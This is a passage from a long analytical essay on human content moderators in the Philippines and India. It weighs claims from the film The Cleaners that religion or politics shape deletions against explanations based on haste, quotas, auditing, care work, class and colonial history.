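The directors have given two explanations for another deleted nude, the Pulitzer-winning photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Riesewieck told Maier that moderators had mistaken it for child pornography, which would mean they didn't know its context. In a later interview with NPR, the directors described a moderator who would rather delete it because it shows a naked child and the rules strictly prohibit child nudity. This moderator could have recognized the photograph and still deleted it. Facebook later restored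 the picture, so somebody at the company had the authority to make an exception, but a contractor's employee in Manila may not have felt free to do so.

#### War and its victims

The film dwells on a photograph of drowned refugee children from Libya. No Film School blames its deletion on the Catholic woman and her battle against sin. According to Make the Switch, however, the moderator who discusses the picture says that news media would censor images this graphic. If the rules were vague, the moderator was interpreting them using an idea of what decent newspapers print rather than religious belief.

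A moderator also misidentified a photograph of an American soldier using a dog to frighten a detainee at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. PARIS LA reports that the moderator mistook it for torture by the Islamic State. The moderator probably did not know about Abu Ghraib. Block and Riesewieck describe the moderators as graduates in their early twenties, and someone who was 22 in 2016 was about ten when the Abu Ghraib pictures came out. Riesewieck told VICE that moderators had three to five days to learn all the guidelines, including the flags, uniforms and slogans of 37 terrorist organisations. That training would help them recognise the Islamic State, but it would not teach them about American military prisons.

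Speed may have made the mistake more likely, but a few more seconds wouldn't have helped the moderator identify the place. A moderator who removes what he believes is terrorist propaganda is trying to apply the rule, not override it, even if he has misidentified the army.

Videos of air strikes in Syria are a harder case because there are so many and nobody reports who removed each one. Airwars, a London group that records civilian deaths, tries to save such videos before platforms take them down. According to the Los Angeles Times, the videos get tagged as terrorist propaganda. Software may do some of the tagging, and it also sends suspect images to the moderators.

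In their talk, Block and Riesewieck played one of these clips and asked the audience whether to delete it. Then they added that it might help to investigate war crimes. The exercise shows how much a decision depends on information outside the clip, which audience members would have lacked regardless of their religion.

Instructions also matter greatly for this sort of footage. At MegaTech, the company where Breen and Santos worked, moderators had to leave up nearly all videos from Syria. At another company, or a few years later, the same person might have had to delete them. Riesewieck told VICE that Facebook's list of banned terrorist organisations came from the US Department of Homeland Security, but a year earlier he had told Maier that it came from the CIA, so he may not have been sure. If either version is right, American officials made the most political judgment in the process before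 any moderator saw a video. J.B. Spins' *Sundance ’18* (2018) makes a similar point about the film as a whole, placing the consequential decisions "several hundred pay-grades above" the moderators.

### Can anyone judge 25,000 images a day?

Nearly every account of the film cites the figure 25,000, but the accounts differ on what it measures. Block told Mozilla's podcast that moderators review 25,000 pictures in a shift of eight to ten hours. The Daily Beast calls this a minimum, while the South China Morning Post's *The Facebook of graphic deaths and child porn* says only some moderators see that many. PARIS LA writes that each of more than a thousand moderators in one building removes 25,000 images a day. The Inquirer says all Filipino moderators together erase 25,000.

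The last two versions are almost certainly wrong. A thousand moderators who each removed 25,000 images would remove 25 million a day from a single building. Facebook was then receiving about two million user reports a day, according to Mozilla. Even with other platforms and software adding to the queue, it is hard to see where so many deletions would come from. The Inquirer's version implies too few deletions. It puts the workforce at around 10,000, mostly in poorer countries. If even half of them were Filipinos, each would delete about five images a day.

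That leaves Block's version, in which each moderator reviews 25,000 images a day. Without breaks, an eight-hour shift would allow 1.15 seconds per image and a ten-hour shift 1.44. Riesewieck told VICE that the quota left moderators three to five seconds for each image, but at that speed 25,000 images would take between 21 and 35 hours. Even at two seconds, the pace the directors saw on the laptop, they would take almost 14. Riesewieck also says that moderators mostly watch videos to the end and must choose among about ten reasons each time they click "delete", and nobody could do all this 25,000 times in a day.

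The number might make sense if it counts pictures rather than decisions. At MegaTech, where each video came up as about thirty stills, Breen would have had 45,000 to 60,000 pictures in front of him a day but made far fewer decisions. Moderators in Manila may also have seen many pictures at once, though this is a guess. If three to five seconds is right and each image needed its own decision, a moderator would get through roughly 6,000 to 12,000 in a shift, which fits the "thousands" that Roberts and NPR mention. Facebook told Mozilla that it set no quotas for its moderators.

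By any of these figures, a moderator has no time to weigh the morality of each picture. If she had 25,000 decisions to make and spent one second on each of 24,000 obvious images, she would have just under five seconds for each of the remaining thousand in an eight-hour shift, or twelve seconds in a ten-hour shift. That is enough to notice that a picture is a painting, but hardly enough to think about satire. Block and Riesewieck say that moderators often decide difficult cases as quickly as clear ones anyway.

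So the moderator probably didn't consult her conscience before rejecting the Trump painting. But her faith could still have influenced her decision. People recoil from some pictures before they can think about them, and a strict upbringing could make someone recoil from a nude. Working fast also left her no time to look up a rule that might have corrected her.

### From a Christian country to a deleted post

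Block and Riesewieck believe that faith and politics affect what moderators delete. They argue that guidelines can't settle every case of art, satire or caricature. Moderators must decide these cases within seconds and fear losing their jobs if they can't. The moderators told the directors that they therefore relied on gut feelings. Riesewieck, speaking to PBS, equated these feelings with a person's religious and ideological background.

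The moderators' testimony supports most of this. If several of them said that they went by gut feeling when the guidelines didn't settle a case, then they were judging some borderline items by something other than the rules. But the link from gut feeling to religious belief is Riesewieck's own inference. After a year in the job, a moderator's gut feelings probably also reflect her training, the decisions an auditor marked wrong last week and the thousand pictures she has just seen. If she has learned that approving a nude is a grave error, she will hesitate over one whatever her religious beliefs.

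Riesewieck also told Maier that Filipinos are extremely devout and obedient to authority, and that they suspect sex and rebellion of being tools of the devil. He said this naturally affects their work. Even if one accepts this sweeping stereotype, it could affect their decisions in either direction. Suspicion of sex might lead a moderator to override the client's rules and delete a nude they permit, while obedience to authority might lead her to follow the rules and leave it up against her own convictions.

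The strongest claim comes from Block, who told VICE that almost all the moderators the filmmakers met were proud that Duterte had won. He said some saw their job as an extension of Duterte's and would "just delete what they don't like" in line with the country's politics. Where the rules were clear, those moderators would be overriding them. Block gives no specific post, rule or moderator as an example.

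A moderator who overrode the rules would have been taking a risk. Riesewieck told Mozilla that contractors fired anyone who made more than three mistakes in a month, and Ellen Silver, a vice president at Facebook, said the company audited a sample of decisions every week. But only a small percentage of decisions get checked, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a moderator who made thousands a day and overrode the rules in two or three of them would nearly always get away with it. Block could therefore be right, but an outsider would find it very hard to check.

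PARIS LA states that the Philippines is 90 percent Christian and that the moderators' ideas of sin and evil "shade their interpretation of company guidelines". Make the Switch mentions the same percentage and raises the question of whose values the moderators represent. The national percentage cannot show whether religion affects moderators' decisions, let alone explain one woman's decision about one painting. In an office of a thousand moderators, 900 of them Christian, Christians would make about 90 percent of the wrongful deletions even if religion made no difference to anyone's decisions. To show an effect of faith, someone would have to find that the Christians delete permitted pictures more often than the other hundred moderators, or that devout Christians do so more often than less observant ones.

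Contractors cite the Philippines' Christian history as evidence that its moderators will judge content as Americans would, while the directors, Riesewieck and Block, cite it as evidence that they won't. Neither side compares the decisions of Filipino and American moderators. The directors told Fortmann about a promotional video in which an outsourcing company presented three centuries of Spanish rule and a period of American rule as proof that Filipinos share Western values. Riesewieck also told Buckmaster that Facebook had chosen the Philippines for its Christianity, but a contractor's advertising can't show why a client hired it, and Facebook never answered the directors' letters.

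Cabana, who reviewed the film for The Philippine Reporter, objects to what she calls a "weird blind spot" about religion. A moderator defines her job as finding and eliminating sin, and the film "just lets it hang there". The complaint is fair, because viewers don't learn what the woman counts as a sin, whether that includes cruelty as well as sex, or what she does with a nude that the rules allow. They also don't learn enough about Philippine Catholicism to tell her own views from phrases everyone around her uses, or to compare faith with explanations based on class or care work.

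The directors could reply that they discuss religion at length in their talk and in Riesewieck's book, but in the talk and in interviews they mostly speak of Filipinos in general, which doesn't clarify what this woman meant. A better defence is that they left her statement unexplained because they had no evidence that her faith had changed a decision, and discussing Catholicism would have implied that it had. The film also has only ninety minutes to cover the moderators, Gore, the Syrian archive, censorship in Turkey and anti-Rohingya hatred in Myanmar. But the film, as Cabana notes, sets the stories of censored people beside those of the moderators, which invites viewers to connect her faith with moderation decisions anyway.

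Roberts's work is only a partial check on the film, because she sent the directors to Manila, served as their academic adviser and appears on screen. She also gave a talk with Riesewieck. According to its announcement in the catalogue of TIB, a German library, companies believe that Filipinos, as Christians, are good judges of Western morals. Roberts and the film agree that the work is secretive, fast and badly paid, but her involvement means this isn't independent confirmation. They overlap less on sin, because her article about the film doesn't mention faith. Block's claim that most moderators in Manila see their job as a religious mission rests on what 15 to 20 people told him and Riesewieck.

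## Filipino scholars and Manila reporting: faith, class, care work and colonial history

Other outsiders got moderators in Manila to talk. Adrian Chen, the journalist who published Facebook's leaked manual in 2012, went there for Wired in 2014. In 2019 the Washington Post interviewed 14 current and former moderators in the city, including a man called Lester who prays every week to forget what he saw.

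To explain why moderators describe the job in moral terms, scholars have since pointed mainly to the Philippines' history as an American colony, its supply of care workers to the United States and its insecure middle class, and have given religion little weight.

### What the reporters found

In a WNYC Studios radio interview, *The Unseen World of Content Moderation*, Chen described visiting moderators who worked for Whisper, an app for sharing secrets anonymously. Most services checked only flagged posts, but moderators in the Philippines looked at every post on Whisper. A whiteboard listed what to look for, including pornography, pictures of minors, violence and hate speech.

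Moderation companies told Chen that Filipinos, as people of a former American colony, have a better sense of what Americans find objectionable. Whisper's headquarters still sent its moderators regular reports on American pop culture, so that if Justin Bieber was in the news, they would know that a burst of posts about a "Justin" wasn't bullying of a private person. Knowing such facts wouldn't make a moderator share American attitudes to nudity or swearing.

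Chen also met Maria, who double-checked moderators' decisions for an American cloud storage company. She worried about the people she supervised, because the job had apparently made some of them so suspicious of others that they wouldn't leave their children with babysitters. A moderator who talks about a sinful world may therefore have learned that view at church or on the job, and it's hard to separate the two influences from a single interview.

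In a published conversation, Chen's *The Internet's Invisible Sin-Eaters*, Roberts told Chen that the North American moderators she had interviewed had a real sense of altruism, and asked whether he had found the same in Manila. He replied with a remark about online harassment and did not compare the two groups.

The Post's interviewees spoke more openly about their motives. For *Content moderators at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter see the worst of the web*, Dwoskin and colleagues (2019) interviewed people who had moderated for those companies, Instagram and the video-streaming app Periscope through contractors such as Accenture and Cognizant. They described nightmares, paranoia and colleagues who broke down at their desks, though many said they had left without ill effects. Several called themselves silent heroes who protect Americans from the ills of their own society. Some looked for harmful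 posts in their free time to report them.

A moderator who reports posts on her day off clearly sees the job as more than a wage. But she is then acting as an ordinary user, and somebody else decides whether the posts stay up.

One Indonesian interviewee, who judged posts about his own country, took comfort in thinking that he prevented radicalisation whenever he removed a post with an Islamic State flag. If the rules banned such posts, he had to remove them anyway, and his politics only made doing so more satisfying.

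### Lester's prayers

Lester was 33 when the Post interviewed him. He had an engineering degree and about ten years of call-centre experience when he moved to moderation in 2017, first for YouTube and then for Twitter. Over eight months he saw roughly ten murders a month and at least 1,000 items about suicide. Tall buildings still gave him flashbacks. He was also ashamed that he now searched at night for the kind of sexual footage he had first seen at work.

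The South China Morning Post's *In the Philippines, content moderators at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter see some…*, a partial reprint of the article, includes his account of going every week for the past year to a chapel in a shopping mall. He and a church brother asked God there to "white out" the images from his memory.

Lester had left the job a year earlier, and his visits to the chapel seem to have begun at about that time. If so, they can't have influenced what he deleted. He was already religious when he worked as a moderator, and used to send Bible quotes to friends and colleagues on his way to work. But the decisions he describes would have been much the same for an atheist. He had to judge whether someone had touched a child's genitals by accident or on purpose, and whether a video of a knife attack showed a real killing. These are questions of fact that his religion could hardly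 have answered.

The Post does not report that he removed anything because of his faith, such as a cartoon that mocked Jesus without breaking any rule. But he found YouTube's policies confusing, so he probably had to decide some borderline cases himself, and his beliefs may have influenced those decisions.

Roberts writes in *Commercial Content Moderation* that the demands of employers and platforms supersede moderators' own moral codes. The job certainly requires this, but the claim seems too strong as an account of what moderators always do, given how Green, one of Roberts's own interviewees, dealt with Bible verses in readers' comments.

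Lester also had practical reasons to seek help in a chapel. Moderators told the Post that their confidentiality agreements kept them from confiding in friends. Lester said he couldn't afford mental health treatment, but a church brother's help was free. His prayers may therefore reflect a lack of other help as well as his beliefs.

It is less clear whether faith helps moderators cope. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On standard questionnaires, 25.9 percent scored high enough for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5 percent for probable depression. Among the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma, the PTSD figure was 47.8 percent. Such questionnaires can overstate how many people have a disorder. In a smaller American sample, five of 19 moderators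 scored above the PTSD cutoff, but clinical interviewers found the disorder in only one.

The same survey had 16 questions about daily spiritual experience, such as a sense of connection with God. Moderators who scored higher on these had almost exactly the same symptoms as the rest, once Gauthier and colleagues had adjusted for stress, social support and ways of coping. (The standardised coefficient was −0.04 for both PTSD and depression, which is close to no relationship at all.)

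This result doesn't show that Lester's prayers are useless. If churchgoing helps mainly by giving people company, adjusting for social support would hide the benefit. More than two thirds of the respondents identified as South Asian, and there is no separate result for Filipinos. Moderators who had told fewer people about their job had worse symptoms, a finding that does fit Lester's situation. Silence may have harmed them, although people who feel ill may talk less.

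In interviews for *Rated SPG* (2024), Nangan, Antaran and other psychology undergraduates at Central Philippine University asked five TikTok moderators with more than a year in the job what keeps them going. They grouped the answers about coping under workplace support, colleagues, self-care routines and money. They had no heading for faith, though probably not through lack of interest, since their acknowledgements begin by thanking God.

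The thesis is weak evidence because student researchers interviewed only five people. Its themes are also summaries, so prayer could easily have been included under self-care. Still, the thesis is a small reason to doubt Block's claim that most moderators in Manila see the job as a religious mission. It is even weaker evidence on whether values affect decisions, because the students studied well-being and motivation and had no decisions to compare with the rules.

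### Posts from the rest of the world

In India and the United States, moderators mostly judge posts from their own country. Dwoskin and colleagues found that moderators in Manila receive posts from all over the world, in as many as ten languages they don't speak. The moderators said they asked a fluent colleague if one was at work. Otherwise they used Google Translate and Urban Dictionary, a user-written slang dictionary, but these sometimes confused them further. Jonathan Corpus Ong, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, draws the same contrast between the three countries in *Jonathan Corpus Ong on Digital Labor in the Phillipines*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet.

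It is harder to attribute a Manila moderator's mistake to her beliefs when she relies on machine translation. Suppose a Catholic moderator there deletes a joke in Portuguese about the Virgin Mary that the rules allow. Her faith could be the reason, but she may also have read a poor translation and taken the joke for a threat. If an Indian moderator deletes a permitted joke about a Hindu god in her own language, bad translation can't be the reason, though haste or a poor grasp of the rules still could be.

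Language matters less when moderators judge pictures. The best-known story of a cultural clash over pictures comes from India. Some people told Chen that a company had tried outsourcing moderation there and given up because the moderators couldn't tell a risqué photograph from a forbidden one. The rule supposedly depended on the size of the bikini, but the Indian team deleted every bikini picture.

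This closely resembles the story about beach photographs that Breen, a former moderator in California, told Roberts. The two could well be versions of one rumour, so they shouldn't count as separate cases. Chen's version adds a fiddly rule, and a team that finds a rule too hard to apply may delete everything to be safe, regardless of its members' views on bikinis. Chen also heard the story from people who were explaining why the work had gone to the Philippines instead.

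Nicole Wong, who helped set up Google's early enforcement teams, told the Post she had been reluctant to outsource moderation because moderators need a fine understanding of law and culture. She doubted that contractors anywhere abroad could do the work without close supervision. She worried about bad judgment calls, which even moderators without strong convictions can make.

The Post's figures suggest that moderators had more time to think than most accounts of *The Cleaners* imply. Twitter's moderators often had to review as many as 1,000 items a day. In a nine-hour shift without breaks, that leaves about half a minute for each item, which is enough time to read a short post twice and have doubts about it.

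Companies expected accuracy scores above 95 percent. A moderator who made 1,000 decisions a day and deleted five nudes that the rules allowed, because they offended her, would lose only half a percentage point even if auditors checked every decision.

Philippine law gives employers considerable power to enforce such targets. *Better in Moderation* (Abuel, 2024), a note in the Philippine Law Journal, cites court decisions that let companies acting in good faith set performance standards and dismiss workers who miss them. Abuel, then a recent law graduate, wants the law to treat moderation as hazardous work, with corresponding protection and compensation. Her description of working conditions draws heavily on the Post, so it doesn't independently confirm the Post's findings. But the court decisions are separate evidence that a moderator risks her job if she defies the rules often enough to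 lower her score.

### Care, race and class

Religion readily explains why a moderator would use the word "sin", but it is less useful for explaining why some moderators say they are protecting Americans, or why one man told the Post that he and his colleagues were like the first responders on 9/11.

Marte-Wood and Dimatulac Santos (2021), in *Circuits of Care*, see moderation as the latest form of a long American dependence on Filipino care workers. On this view, a moderator in Manila looks after American users much as a Filipino nurse in an American hospital looks after patients, except that the users never meet her and mostly don't know she exists. This would explain why moderators want recognition as well as pay, and why they talk about protecting foreigners in particular. A wish to fight sin wouldn't explain the focus on foreigners, because it would apply just as much to posts from Quezon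 City.

Marte-Wood and Dimatulac Santos base part of their argument on *The Cleaners*, opening with a close reading of the film. They quote the woman who calls herself a preventer of sin, so they and the film's directors are interpreting the same testimony. The Post's "silent heroes" are better support because they come from other interviews. In *Remote Carework and the International Division of Reproductive Labor*, Santos describes a newer job that also fits the argument, in which workers in the Philippines and Mexico watch over elderly Americans through tablets, appearing on screen as animated pets.

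But moderators elsewhere do emotional work too. In *Corporeal moderation*, Jereza (2021) did fieldwork among contractors' staff who moderated Facebook in the United States and Ireland, and found that they managed feelings for themselves and for the platform. If Irish moderators do this as well, emotional work is probably part of the job. The history of Filipino care work may then explain who got the job better than how they talk about it.

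Care and faith would often lead to the same decision. A moderator who wants to protect users and one who wants to prevent sin might both delete a borderline nude image. They should differ on a rude but harmless joke about a priest, which could offend the second moderator but gives the first no reason to delete it. Neither the scholars nor the reporters asked moderators about such a post.

Baek's (2022) master's thesis from York University in Toronto, *Ignored and Deleted*, focuses on race. It argues that social media companies use Filipino moderators as a "racialized media filter", meaning that the industry treats a group of people as naturally suited to absorbing harm so that others don't have to. The thesis compares them with the Chinese migrants who helped build America's transcontinental railway in the nineteenth century, whom employers had cast as people who felt no pain. Baek thinks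 that contractors now promote Filipinos' familiarity with America, that the industry prizes moderators for their "resilience", and that trauma is therefore part of what the companies are buying.

Baek quotes the clearest evidence for the sales pitch, a web page from the Manila contractor MicroSourcing. The page describes a former US colony with a "90% Christian population" and a culture so westernised that working with Filipinos feels almost identical to working with Americans or Australians. Platforms are less open with their users about outsourcing moderation there. Chen told Salon (2014) that people might be nervous if they realised their posts were going to the Philippines.

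*Moderating the 'worst of humanity'* (Breslow, 2018) also connects the removal of sexual content in the Philippines to colonial history. This is compatible with a religious explanation, because Spanish rule brought Catholicism to the islands.

Baek can explain why companies praise moderators as resilient heroes while giving them so little help, which faith can't explain. Lester noticed the stereotype himself, telling the Post, "People think, because we're Filipinos, we are happy people." But Baek relies on the film, press reports and company documents and did no new interviews. Some of those documents also support a simpler explanation. TaskUs, a contractor with about 70 percent of its staff in the Philippines, told American regulators that operating there and in India lets it offer competitive prices. Dozens of moderators in the United States also gave the Post accounts similar to those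 from Manila, so companies evidently expose Americans to the same harm.

Ong's explanation is about class. When Ethan Zuckerman, the podcast's host, asked him how moderation plays out in "a very conservative Catholic culture", Ong didn't mention the Church. He said that people who do such difficult work need to believe it does some good. Many moderators, he said, belong to a lower middle class that can easily slip back into poverty, in a country with frequent natural disasters and a weak safety net. He added that the government promotes outsourcing as a way to earn a living without leaving one's family to work abroad.

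Pay and conditions fit this account well. One man told Chen that his lowest offer was $300 a month and that he eventually earned about $500. Lester made about $480 at Twitter's contractor, which let him support his grandmother. Chen found that the big Philippine firms offered full-time jobs with benefits, which Roberts had rarely seen among moderators elsewhere. Workers with such jobs have good reason to stay and, if Ong is right, to find a moral justification for staying.

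But Ong has little direct evidence about moderators. He tried to interview them, which he told Reimagining the Internet "proved very difficult", and studied paid political trolls instead. When Zuckerman asked whether the trolls were the same sorts of people as the moderators, Ong said "absolutely". Some of the trolls had degrees from the country's top universities and had answered advertisements for a "social media community manager".

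The trolls had similar backgrounds to the moderators and also had to live with an unpleasant job. Ong describes them telling themselves they could stomach it for three months, then extending the contract for another three. That is an excuse, whereas the moderators in the Post's reporting claimed to be doing good. So class can't be the whole explanation, and part of the difference is probably that removing child abuse material is easier to be proud of than smearing a candidate.

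Lester fits Ong's view better. He now sells life insurance from a call centre and urges his former colleagues to quit moderation, a job he thinks machines should do. He still prays every week but no longer needs a reason to keep moderating.

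## Interviews with moderators in India: rules, targets and personal judgment

Reporters and scholars in Manila mostly learned how moderators felt about the job and why they stayed, while researchers in India have looked more closely at how moderators make decisions. In *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) report on interviews with 16 moderators in India, and they also watched at least two moderators work over a shared screen. They explain moderators' decisions partly by personal judgment, but the bad decisions they describe in most detail happened because moderators were rushing.

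### How moderators settle what a post means

In organisation studies, sensemaking is how people decide what an unclear situation means so that they can act on it. They usually stop at the first explanation that seems plausible, even if another would fit just as well. Chatterjee and colleagues apply the idea to moderators working in an industry with many different policies and constant demands for efficiency. A moderator who changes clients or misses an update can easily apply a previous client's rule or an outdated one.

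According to Chatterjee and colleagues, four mental processes together shape a moderator's decision: pattern identification, subjective perceptions, shared knowledge and process optimisation. In an invented example, a flagged photograph from Spain shows a woman on a beach in a bikini printed with a Hindu goddess. The moderator may recognise it as a beach picture like hundreds she has approved (pattern identification). The print may strike her as insulting or merely tasteless (subjective perception). A colleague may have told her that this client removes religious insults only when the caption attacks believers (shared knowledge). She also knows which button will get her to the next item sooner (process optimisation). A real moderator probably wouldn't go through the four processes in order.

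Her religion could affect how she perceives the print. If the rules left the matter open, that would be conviction as interpretation. But subjective perceptions presumably cover much more than belief. A moderator's impression that a speaker sounds sarcastic or that a boy looks under 18 is also subjective.

Chatterjee and colleagues also found that experienced moderators remember how they interpreted one post and apply that interpretation to later ones. If a devout moderator removes the goddess picture because it offends her, and nobody corrects her, she may remove the next similar picture out of habit, without feeling offended.

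In the researchers' view, moderators therefore aim for plausible decisions more than consistent ones. Two moderators could each interpret the rule reasonably and still treat the same picture differently, without overriding the rule or differing in religion, perhaps because they had asked different colleagues.

### Four clicks or two

The moderators in the study routinely had around 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That leaves about 19 seconds per item without breaks, or about 17 with an hour's break. The items came from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East.

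In an article for The Conversation, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), the three researchers describe how this pace affects decisions. A 28-year-old woman who moderated audio for an Indian platform told them she would never recommend "de-ranking" a post, or making it less visible, because it took too long. They saw on her screen that de-ranking took four steps, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. She skipped posts flagged for de-ranking, so impersonations, for example, often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

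Assuming each step takes two seconds, de-ranking a post takes four seconds longer than removing it. A moderator who did this a hundred times in a shift would lose nearly seven minutes, or about 21 items at the pace above. The same shortcut can also lead to too much removal. According to the university's release, moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove problematic posts altogether because that was the shorter process.

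Someone reading only a log of decisions couldn't tell such a shortcut from political bias. If one of the skipped accounts impersonated a politician the moderator disliked, leaving it up might look partisan even though she did it only to save four seconds.

Another moderator, who worked on text and images, had instructions to remove every word on a profile that software had highlighted in yellow as a possible violation. Moderators are supposed to check whether such a word is part of a joke or an insult, but the researchers watched her remove flagged words without considering the context. The tools that sort posts into queues also often remove the surrounding conversation, so she might not have been able to tell the difference even if she had tried.

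Here the word list matters more than the moderator's opinion of the words. If the list included a caste slur, she would remove both a post that used the slur to attack someone and a victim's post quoting it to describe an attack, whatever she thought about caste. She would be following her supervisor's instructions but possibly breaking the platform's rules, which may have required her to consider the context.

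None of the examples in the Conversation article concerns religion, caste, nudity or party politics. The article is much better evidence that moderators make wrong decisions because of haste than because of their beliefs.

Belief may have more influence on how moderators shorten the rules. Chatterjee and colleagues found that moderators develop lists of "dos and don'ts" over time and may reduce long guidelines to a few ethically unambiguous violations they can remember. Almost everyone would list child abuse, but what else seems unambiguous depends partly on a person's ethics. A moderator who finds all nudity indecent might remember the ban but forget the exception for paintings, which a moderator who loves satire might remember. This is a guess, and testing it would mean comparing different moderators' mental lists.

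Most people are more careful when someone is watching, so a moderator who skips posts in front of a researcher probably skips them on ordinary days too. Watching over a shared screen is less suitable for catching moderators who let their politics override the rules, since they would have good reason to follow the rules for the hour they are watched.

### What the contract lets a moderator decide

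Sana Ahmad, a researcher in Berlin who studies work, has studied the Indian industry for longer and focuses more on who controls the work than on what moderators believe. In *A risk worth taking* (2018), written before her fieldwork, she named the lack of access to company policies and workers' testimony as a main difficulty.

She did the fieldwork between January and April 2019. *Who moderates my social media?* (2023) draws on 35 interviews, including nine with moderators and three with "content operators", who worked for Indian or regional platforms and either moderated posts or supervised freelancers. The rest were with contractors' managers, domestic social media companies, trade unions and civil society organisations. No international social media company took part. She found most of the workers on an international networking website for professionals and the others through people she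 had already met.

Even finding the right people to interview was hard. In *Within and Without* (2019), she recalls that many potential interviewees didn't understand the term "content moderation", because Indian companies rarely use it. *Moderating in Obscurity* (2022), a chapter she wrote with Martin Krzywdzinski, gives job titles that contractors use instead, such as "system analyst" and "process executive".

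No employer chose her interviewees, which is an advantage over the list of moderators that a Canadian firm gave Roberts. But people with profiles on a professional networking site probably want a career in the industry. They might talk freely about low pay but be reluctant to admit defying a client's rules.

Sana Ahmad found that moderators' authority depends on the agreement between the platform and the contractor. Under some agreements, they can delete a post and ban the user. Under others, they only tag a flagged post with the policy it seems to break, and a quality analyst or team leader may make the final decision. The platform either develops the moderation software itself or sets strict standards for it.

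Her dissertation, *Ground Control* (2023), extends the research to 66 interviews, three participant observations and 99 survey responses. She concludes that technology firms directly control the outsourced work and standardise it so heavily that moderators have little discretion.

This is compatible with the role that Chatterjee and colleagues give to subjective perceptions, because the two studies are about different kinds of freedom. Sana Ahmad mainly studies what moderators may do to a post, while Chatterjee and colleagues mainly study how they decide what it means. A moderator who can only tag a comment must still judge whether it is hate speech. If her team leader accepts nearly all her tags, her judgment usually determines the outcome, even though she has no formal power to decide. Conversely, a moderator who can ban users may have to follow a rule so precise that her views make no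 difference.

Some moderators told Sana Ahmad that their work was necessary to protect the world from harmful content. She notes that the contractors' managers thought so too. This supports the suspicion, raised by the talk of a "healthy" platform in *The Cleaners*, that moderators get some of their moral language from their employers. One moderator who had worked on live streams described reporting suicide attempts to an office in California and added, "It is my job to safeguard the societies". The quotation gives a motive for the work and doesn't mention religion.

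She also found that contractors assign moderators to queues, such as hate speech or spam, mostly arbitrarily, which would help anyone looking for bias. If devout moderators could choose the nudity queue, they might remove more pictures simply because they saw more violations. Arbitrary assignment reduces this problem, so a contractor could compare moderators in the same queue to learn something about their standards, but it would also need to know their beliefs to check for bias.

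### Is culture to blame for the mistakes?

Sabrina Ahmad spent a year at the Oxford Internet Institute studying culture in Indian content moderation. She interviewed Indian moderators, executives at their firms and policy specialists at American platforms. In *Don’t Blame Your Indian Content Moderator* (2019), she concludes that allegations of cultural bias are "largely unsupported" and that people often blame culture for problems caused by unclear policies.

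Her best argument is that critics apply a double standard. They attribute an Indian moderator's mistakes to Indian culture, but attribute the mistakes of moderators in general to complicated rules or poor training. Yet reviewers at Facebook often disagree about hate speech, and American moderators also find the platforms' policies hard to decipher.

One of the mistakes she discusses involved a video of schoolboys fighting. YouTube's rules at the time prohibited footage of minors fighting, but an Indian team took the boys for adults and left the video up, according to a former American moderator who told the story in 2016. The account is unusual because it includes the item, the rule and the decision. Nothing in it suggests that the team approved of fighting or disliked the rule. They misjudged the boys' ages, perhaps because they didn't know what American schoolboys look like, and better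 information would have corrected the mistake without changing anyone's beliefs.

She also mentions the bikini story that Breen told Roberts, which isn't a further case.

But one of her interviewees provides stronger evidence for a cultural explanation. Samantha (a pseudonym), who moderated for a major video streaming platform, said the company eventually removed its India team. The team considered some content too sexual that seemed harmless to her American colleagues, whom she remembers objecting, "But she's got her clothes on."

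Samantha was better placed to know than Breen, who heard his story second-hand. If the rules clearly allowed clothed women and the team knew it, removing videos of them meant overriding the rules. If the rules banned "sexually suggestive" content without defining it, the team was interpreting them by Indian standards of decency. Samantha quotes no rule and describes no specific video, so either could be true. Shared standards of decency also aren't the same as personal conviction. A moderator with no strong feelings about bare skin may still assume that everybody considers a certain dance obscene.

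Sabrina Ahmad acknowledges that training was sometimes insufficient for sexual content, where beliefs about decency would be most likely to show. Her conclusion therefore seems fair for Indian moderation in general but too strong for sexual content. Experiments with Indian moderators can test the influence of belief more directly.

Sabrina Ahmad's interviewees also disagree somewhat with those of Chatterjee and colleagues about how well employers prepare moderators. An executive told her that his firm gave moderators three weeks of strict training, including lessons on the client's culture. Chatterjee and colleagues call the training vague. The executive had a commercial reason to praise it, but the two accounts may describe different firms. A moderator whom Ahmad calls Kirit said he had good guidelines that ran to 80 to 90 pages, though a moderator can consult few of those pages in 19 seconds.

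### What a 95 percent target allows

Chatterjee and colleagues report that moderators must be at least 95 percent accurate. With a daily quota of 1,500 decisions, that allows 75 mismatches with the auditor. The quota is far below the 25,000 images a day that people often quote for Manila. But it is nearly twice the number of videos and images that Monsumi Murmu, a moderator in a village in Jharkhand, watches to help train AI systems, which is about 800 a day according to The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate*.

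Now assume that 5 percent of the items are borderline. No study gives this figure, and the true share will vary between queues. A moderator would then see 75 borderline items a day, the same as the number of mismatches allowed. She could decide all of them by her religious or political convictions, have an auditor disagree every time, and still score 95 percent.

That assumes she makes no mistakes on the other 1,425 items, which is unlikely at this speed. If we also assume she gets 3 percent of those wrong, she has about 43 mismatches, not counting borderline items. Her score would then depend heavily on how often the auditor agrees with her on the borderline items.

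| Auditor's response to the 75 borderline decisions | Score with no other mistakes | Score with 43 other mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with all | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| Disagrees with half | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Agrees with all | 100% | 97.1% |

Counting ordinary mistakes, she narrowly fails if the auditor disagrees with even half of her borderline decisions. She passes comfortably if the auditor shares her leaning. Her convictions could then decide every borderline item without causing a mismatch, and the contractor would record her as a good moderator.

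Moderators and contractors told Sana Ahmad that software catches the most extreme material first, so the share of borderline items could also be higher than 5 percent. At 10 percent, a moderator would have 150 borderline items, and the auditor could disagree with her on half of them before she missed her target, again if she made no other mistakes.

### Guessing the auditor's answer

The arithmetic shows how far a moderator could depart from the rules without being penalized, but she may not want to try. Contractors can punish her for missing targets, so the safest course is to set her own views aside and decide as she thinks the auditor would. Kirit received a quality report every day, so he would soon have learned which of his decisions the auditors rejected.

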